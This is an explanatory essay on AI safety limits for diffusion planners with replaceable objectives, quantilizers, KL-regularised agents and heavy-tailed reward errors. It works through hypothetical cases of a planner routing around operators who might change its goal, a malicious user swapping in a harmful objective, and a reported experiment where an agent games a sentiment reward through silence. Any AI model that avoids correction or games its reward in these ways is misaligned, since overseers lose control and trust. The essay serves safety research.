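The clean plan can be estimated by reversing the formula that added noise during training, with the network's guess in place of the true noise. A hand-written formula can then score a recognisable plan without further training. But *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?* (2026) notes that the estimate is least accurate early in sampling and when several different plans are possible. If a robot could pass a pillar on either side, the estimate may be an average that runs straight through it, and a collision penalty would then correct a plan the robot was never going to follow. Su and colleagues therefore applied guidance mainly at the middle noise levels and limited its size. In early runs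 without a stable limit, some plans ended more than a kilometre off the road.

If the prior lacks the wanted behaviour, engineers may have to change the prior. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a driving planner on three real maps that were not in its training data. The planner had several sets of expert weights, and they tried eight ways of choosing among them for each scene. None did better on average than always using the same expert, while reward-based fine-tuning on 20 local scenes helped much more. But fine-tuning moves part of the objective into the weights, and changing J later won't remove it.

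### Retargeting a search inside a network

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a similar swap for AI systems that don't have a separate objective. He assumed that training produces a general search process inside the network, and that the network's internal concepts correspond to ones people can recognise. With good enough tools for reading networks, people could then find the concept they want the AI to pursue, such as the user's intentions, and make it the target of the search.

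If this worked, people would set the system's goal directly. That would solve the inner alignment problem, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its training was supposed to instil. Wentworth acknowledges that people would still have to choose the right goal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The main objection in the comments is that good search depends on goal-specific shortcuts. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves, but much of its speed comes from rules for recognising positions that are likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless, and it would lose most of its skill even though it could still search.

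Rohin Shah argued that most of the work in planning is generating good candidates, whether a system compares ten plans or a million. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between any two points is a useful estimate of the trip's length, even though it ignores the walls. He also suggested that a network could call its search repeatedly on smaller problems, so people would need to change only the outermost goal. Shah agreed that this design was plausible but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

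A diffusion planner avoids much of this difficulty. Engineers wrote the sampler and supplied J themselves, so nobody has to find the search inside the network or work out where the goal is stored. They can replace J without interpretability tools and check that the new J is in use.

Shah's point still applies, because the prior generates the candidates. Diffuser's maze prior, which favours no destination, resembles Wentworth's environment-specific shortcut. The cable-bagging policy is closer to Stockfish, because its grip suits one job. A learned return predictor is also specific to a goal, so engineers have to replace it along with the reward. J can depend only on what the plan or its inputs represent. Wentworth hoped to use concepts such as the user's intentions, but a table of positions and motor commands doesn't contain them.

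*Searching for Goals* gives some idea of how much harder the internal version is. It describes a network with about 5 million weights, trained by reinforcement learning to play Craftax, a game in which a character gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers first looked for the agent's current goal in its internal activity. Simple classifiers could predict likely goals from that activity, but classifiers given only the game screen did about as well. Steering the agent with what the classifiers had learned from its activity didn't change its goals.

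Changing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights made the original agent about as good at the new task as the fine-tuned copy. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the agent has reflexes that can be partly redirected, and they found no long-range planning that they could point at a new goal. Each goal required another round of training to find its own set of weights. The study covers only one small agent, and the researchers call part of the evidence inconclusive. They also cite work on another agent that does plan internally, though its environment didn't offer other goals to test.

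### How much safety a swap provides

Changing a diffusion planner's goal takes little computing time. Bucker and colleagues' guidance added about 12 milliseconds to a 61-millisecond calculation, not counting the time the robot needed to recognise objects. The weights don't change, so if the new objective turns out badly, the owner can restore the old J and α, although this won't undo anything the robot has already done.

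The prior also has no evident incentive to prevent the change. Its denoising loss never rewarded keeping a particular objective J, and in Diffuser the network doesn't receive J as an input.

But changing J is a poor way to stop a robot. If the warehouse owner scores waiting 1 and everything else 0, the robot still plans something else about once in 149 plans at α = 5. If it made 20 plans a second, as Zheng and colleagues' driving planner can, it would make such a plan about every seven seconds. An emergency stop belongs in the replanning loop or the motors, where it doesn't depend on what the sampler draws.

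Replacing the objective also leaves in place the habits inherited from the prior, as when the robot kept preferring the mug. To remove a habit, an owner has to either identify it and write a penalty strong enough to outweigh it, or retrain the prior.

#### Swaps by other people

Anyone who has the prior can replace the objective, whatever its maker intended. Su and colleagues needed only to run released models forwards, without updating their weights, and Du and Song steered a policy they had not trained. Both teams had legitimate aims, but the same methods would also serve a harmful objective. In Du and Song's system, swapping the wanted and unwanted pictures would instruct the policy to bring about the outcome it was meant to avoid.

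In the warehouse, a malicious user could replace J with an objective that scores the work-area route 1 and everything else 0. At α = 10, the robot would take that route in 99.6% of runs, even though only one recording in a hundred shows it. The owner's audit of the original J would not cover the replacement. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model to do harm, but replacing J requires no data collection or training.

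Keeping the weights on a server that accepts only approved objectives would make this harder. But if the server also returned unlimited unguided plans, a user could still rank them with a private objective. By the table's estimate, 230 plans would give a 90% chance of finding one that crosses the work area. The server would also have to limit the number of plans or check what each one does.

### Planning around a future swap

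A planner might also act to prevent its operators from changing its objective, even if its prior has no goals of its own. It would be enough for the prior to predict the operators accurately and for J to depend on what happens after they intervene.

Suppose the warehouse robot's state included its operators, and in the recordings somebody in the office reassigned passing robots half the time. The robot can go past the office or use a back aisle, and the prior gives each route a probability of one half. J, the number of deliveries, is two if the robot keeps its present job and zero if somebody reassigns it. At α = 5, the guided robot takes the back aisle in 67% of runs.

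Correcting the sampler's optimism about chance events would worsen the robot's tendency to avoid the people who can change J. The uncorrected sampler mostly draws plans in which nobody intervenes, so the office looks almost as good as the back aisle. If engineers make the sampler average over what the operators might do, the office is worth one delivery and the back aisle is worth two, and the robot avoids the office in more than 99% of runs. Better predictions would also strengthen this tendency.

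There is no direct evidence that diffusion planners do this. In the experiments on Diffuser, Diffusion Model Predictive Control and Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner, researchers changed the objective themselves, and the plans had no entries for the researchers or for a future change. Because these planners couldn't represent such a change, their lack of resistance is weak evidence about planners that could. Newer priors represent more of the planner's surroundings. Zheng and colleagues' planner predicts the movements of nearby vehicles, and the models that Su and colleagues guided can generate future scenes, though neither experiment gave the planner a reason to predict the people who set its objective.

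Engineers can reduce the risk by leaving operators and their controls out of the state, or by scoring only the next few seconds, so that J does not reward the robot for keeping its current goal. A learned value function can undo the second precaution. In Zhou and colleagues' standard objective, for example, J adds an estimate of the reward after the plan ends, which could include reward the robot would lose if somebody changed its goal.

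## The trajectory prior as a limit on the objective

People will audit or replace an objective only if they suspect something is wrong with it. The prior might offer some protection even when they don't. If the recordings it was trained on show acceptable behaviour, and guidance can move the planner only a limited distance from that behaviour, a faulty objective can do only limited harm.

### How much guidance can raise a probability

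Suppose the objective J always lies between 0 and M. Write p_α for the guided distribution at strength α:

p_α(τ) = p(τ) · exp(αJ(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(αJ) over the prior. J is never negative, so each exponential in that average is at least 1, and therefore Z is too. J never exceeds M, so the exponential on top is at most exp(αM). No trajectory can become more than exp(αM) times as likely as it was under the prior. Adding up the trajectories that make up any event E gives

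p_α(E) ≤ exp(αM) · p(E)

By the same argument, guidance raises the average of any non-negative cost by at most a factor of exp(αM). The bound does not depend on J being correct, so it holds even if J is mistaken or has been sabotaged.

In the four-route example, M is 2. At α = 1 the factor is 7.39, so the work-area route, with a prior probability of 1%, can't exceed 7.4%. Its actual probability is 5.3%. At α = 5 the factor is 22,026. The bound is then 220, which doesn't limit the probability because it is above 1, and the robot takes the route in 88% of runs. The bound for this route reaches 1 at α ≈ 2.3 and is uninformative from there on.

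Engineers could build the limit into the sampler by clipping J and capping α. If αM is at most 4.6, no objective can make anything more than about 100 times as likely as it is under the prior. A large penalty weakens this guarantee because M is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so subtracting 1,000 for a collision makes M at least 1,000. A sharper version of the bound replaces M with the highest score in E minus the average score under the prior, which a rarely applied penalty hardly changes. For the work-area route at α = 1, this version gives a bound of 6.0%.

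Engineers also need to know p(E), which they can estimate by drawing unguided plans and counting how many contain E. If 30,000 plans contain no crossing, the probability of a crossing is below about one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If guidance can multiply that probability by at most 100, the guided probability stays below about 1%. This estimate covers only events that the engineers can recognise, in the situations they tested.

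The bound applies to the ideal guided distribution, which practical samplers only approximate. In Su and colleagues' early runs, some driving plans ended more than a kilometre off the road. These plans presumably had almost no probability under the prior, so the ideal distribution would almost never have produced them. Choosing among finished plans is safer in this respect. If a planner draws N unguided plans and keeps the one with the highest score, the chosen plan can belong to E only if at least one of the N does, and the probability of that is at most N·p(E). This holds for any J, however extreme its scores, as long as nothing adjusts the plan afterwards.

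### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, applies a similar limit through the selection rule. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, picking from the top tenth has an expected cost at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and picking from the top hundredth at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cost limit achieves a higher expected utility.

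For the warehouse robot, q = 0.135 gives the same factor of 7.39 as guided sampling at α = 1.

| Route | Prior | Guided, α = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Go to the charger | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Deliver by the corridor | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Deliver through the work area | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The quantilizer delivers every parcel, while the guided robot delivers 42%, but the quantilizer reaches the 7.4% limit on the work area. It also uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying J by 5 does not affect its choices. A diffusion planner could imitate it by drawing 1,000 unguided plans and choosing one of the best 135 at random.

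In the online thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, the questioner asks why the rule keeps the very top of the ranking, where the strangest actions are likely to be. Discarding the top 1% would remove exactly the work-area route. One respondent agrees that cutting off the top can be best if the objective's errors grow quickly enough at high scores. But this requires knowing where the errors are, which the ordinary quantilizer doesn't. In a different warehouse, the rarest and fastest route might be a good one.

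The cost guarantee has a gap that matters for planners. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits what the designer wants into a stated reward and an unstated one, and the guarantee holds only if the unstated one has an upper limit. Suppose half the recorded trips bring an unstated benefit of 100 and the other half an unstated harm of 100, so the average is zero. A quantilizer that keeps the top half by speed might keep only the harmful trips. The average harm would only double, as the guarantee allows, but the benefit that offset it would be gone.

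Carey's experiments were also less encouraging than the theory. In three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the reward every time, and quantilizers did better. But quantilizers outperformed plain imitation only in a hopping task, where imitating the top 1% of demonstrations was clearly better than imitating all of them. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the guarantee doesn't cover two approximations the quantilizers relied on, using only a sample of demonstrations and training a network to copy the best of them.

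In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) try to set the limit from data. They start with a policy known to be safe and a more ambitious, untested one, and cap how much more likely any action can be under the deployed policy than under the safe one. To choose the cap, they reweight violations recorded under the safe policy to make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of risk. They start with a low cap and raise it while that estimate stays within the user's tolerance. The safety guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, provided that the environment doesn't change. When designing biological molecules, a moderate limit also improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

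For ideal guided sampling, this method needs the ratio exp(αJ)/Z, which is easy to estimate from scores of unguided plans. The pessimistic adjustment would matter a great deal in the warehouse, because a log of 100 unguided trips has a 37% chance of containing no work-area crossing, and a simple reweighted estimate would then put the risk at zero for every α. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a related problem for language models. It derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward more strongly must eventually make results worse, and offers a method for tuning the strength that beat keeping the best of N samples.

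### Thousands of plans

All these limits apply to one draw, but a planner draws repeatedly. Suppose an irreversible accident has a probability of one in a million per plan under the prior, and guidance raises that by a factor of 100, to one in 10,000. A robot that replans once a second makes 28,800 plans in an eight-hour shift. If the draws are independent and one bad plan is enough to cause an accident, the chance of an accident during the shift is 94%, compared with 2.8% without guidance. No guidance strength would keep the chance below 1%, because it already exceeds that under the unguided prior.

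This calculation overestimates the risk of harms that take several steps. The robot executes only the first action of each plan, so it may abandon a dangerous plan a second later, before it causes harm.

However, a limit on each choice can be far too weak to prevent harms that build up over many choices. Suppose the robot that blocks a fire exit keeps planning to leave in a few seconds. In the recorded data, a robot in that spot stays for another second half the time, and guidance raises this to 95%. Each choice to stay becomes less than twice as likely, but the chance of staying for a full minute rises from less than one in a quintillion to 4.6%. A commenter in the thread about quantilizers similarly notes that chaining 100 actions at the 99th percentile is not the same as picking a policy at the 99th percentile. MIRI also acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave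 poorly in repeated games.

One answer is to apply the limit to the whole course of behaviour. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for decision processes with finitely many states, using an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty added to the reward at each step, so it can represent a harm that depends on a pattern only if the state records that pattern. The warehouse robot's state, for example, would need a timer for the fire exit. Real robots also have far too many states to list.

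### When the base is a prediction of trusted people

Developers of language models use a related limit. They train the model to earn reward, but penalise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model that only predicts text. The penalty is meant to rule out behaviour that people would avoid, since the base model resembles people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this fails for capable agents if they are kept close to a good Bayesian predictor of trusted people instead of to what those people would actually do.

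In their simplest example, the trusted people never take a certain action, but the predictor is uncertain about this and gives the action a small probability. The predictor is still an excellent approximation of the people. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes takes an action they never take.

The main argument concerns new situations. A Bayesian predictor averages over many hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives more weight to those that a short computer program can express. Any hypothesis that has predicted the demonstrators well has a twin that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened, such as the first power cut, and from then on predicts behaviour that maximises the agent's reward. The recordings can't count against the twin, because the event isn't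 in them. The twin loses weight only for the extra length of its program. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, its weight is about a millionth of the original's.

An optimiser can seek out even a one-in-a-million possibility. Making an event with probability p certain adds ln(1/p) nats of divergence, so exploiting this twin adds about 14 nats. The agent adds this divergence only once, when the event happens, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the amount doesn't depend on how long the agent then follows the twin's predictions. More recordings help only by making the simplest event that hasn't yet happened more complicated to describe, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

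One experiment tested for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the student, and another model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, which made silence on both sides a dependable source of reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which the base model assigned high probability to further silence.

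A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from one in 22,026 under the base model to certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly answer with nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time. Lengthening the conversation with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, although the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

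The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer a predictor into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, with only a small divergence from the predictor's original distribution. It doesn't show that the best ways of getting reward are generally simple, which the theorem's conclusion depends on, and the behaviour it produced, silence, is far from catastrophic. The theory also assumes an idealised predictor that no computer could run.

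### Abstaining when predictions disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over hypotheses with a minimum. Their pessimistic predictor keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

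Suppose three models of the warehouse operators remain plausible:

| Route | Model A | Model B | Model C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Go to the charger | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Deliver by the corridor | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Deliver through the work area | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The robot asks for help with the remaining 5%. Since the minimum for the work area is zero, no finite guidance strength can produce that route. If the true description of the operators is in the set, staying close to the pessimistic predictor keeps the agent at least as close to the operators. Requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several trained models might stand in for the full set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

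*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a practical method with a similar structure. It assumes that at least s of k models are safe, but doesn't require knowing which ones. The method draws an output from a random model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. With the three warehouse models and s = 2, it would accept a corridor trip 93% of the time and a work-area trip half the time. After R rejections, it abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models.

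This doesn't require the set to contain a true hypothesis, but the safe models must overlap enough to agree on something, and Kalai and colleagues note that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Trajectory priors add further obstacles. Estimating the probability of a finished plan takes extra computation because a diffusion model doesn't report it directly. Priors trained on the same recordings would also share the operators' bad habits. And the guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so a robot that replans all day would still accumulate risk.

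Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a Bayesian predictor differently, as a guardrail that estimates the risk of named harms. Uncertainty tends to help here, because a predictor unsure about a new situation assigns some probability to injury, which makes the guardrail stricter. With a divergence limit, the predictor's uncertainty loosens the constraint because it gives some probability to bizarre behaviour. The guardrail covers only harms that somebody has named, whereas a divergence limit is supposed to cover the rest.

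### Objectives with extreme errors

A perfect base distribution wouldn't make a divergence limit reliable either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the stated reward as true value plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging very little from the base policy. When the errors cause the heavy tail, that policy may have no more true value than the base policy.

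Suppose a learned objective for the warehouse gives one plan in t² a score above t. If a planner raises the probability of choosing a plan that scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand, its average score rises by about 2 and it diverges from the trajectory prior by about 0.006 nats. Raising the probability of plans that score above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million achieves about the same gain with a divergence of only about 0.00001 nats, so the planner can exploit more absurd scores while staying closer to the prior.

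Exponential guidance breaks down even more abruptly when J is heavy-tailed. The average of exp(αJ) under the prior is then infinite for every positive α, so Z is infinite and no guided distribution exists to sample from. Clipping J fixes this, and Kwa and colleagues say more generally that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe. A clipped objective can still give the wrong plan the highest score, but the exponential bound then limits the damage.

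Kwa and colleagues didn't find the problem in the two language reward models they tested, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for adversarial text, but a policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points of reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence. They prove that true value can keep rising as the penalty weakens when tails are light, but only if errors are independent of true value, and they think real errors probably aren't. Byrnes's example of an AI that makes films to score well on its own scoring network suggests why, since the plans with the largest errors are also poor ones.

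Later work changes either the penalty or the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies Rényi divergences, which can penalise large increases in rare behaviour more heavily than KL does. The most extreme of these divergences is the logarithm of the largest increase in any outcome's probability, which is the quantity that αM limits. The paper's experiments add heavy tails to the reward artificially, because common reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a pessimistic reward model instead. A policy trained on that reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, while the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model. The objective can therefore provide some of the restraint people want from the base distribution.

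### What carries over to trajectory priors

The exponential bound and the heavy-tail result apply to trajectories directly, because they concern probability distributions. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't, because it is about an average over every hypothesis that a program can express, and a diffusion prior is a single network fitted to recordings. How such a network behaves in unfamiliar situations is an empirical question.

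The prior may be too confident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to predict an expert's action and the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty shrank almost to zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown. The penalty for departing from the predictions then pulled the learner hard towards actions that the demonstrations gave no good reason to predict. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, made learning faster and more stable.

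This result may not transfer either, because those networks output a single Gaussian and a diffusion model can represent much more varied behaviour. The existing evidence is mixed. Diffuser joins recorded paths into routes that nobody demonstrated, which an objective could exploit. But the diffusion policy that responded to pictures of cats and dogs with movements from its training data looks more like Rudner and colleagues' overconfident networks.

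An overconfident prior would restrain a good objective as well as a bad one. For example, a shelf might fall across the corridor when the prior gives driving around it a probability of only one in a thousand. If the objective can raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of 100, the robot drives around the shelf at most 10% of the time, even if the penalty for hitting shelves is exactly right.

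The same trade-off applies to new tasks. Very rare behaviour needs strong guidance, and a limit loose enough to allow the guidance needed for rare behaviour the owner wants also allows equally rare behaviour that J rewards by mistake. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their own proposal, which they expect to give decent superhuman performance but not the best possible. A tight limit suits a delivery robot, which can stay close to its recordings and still be useful, but not a planner meant to find something that nobody has ever done.
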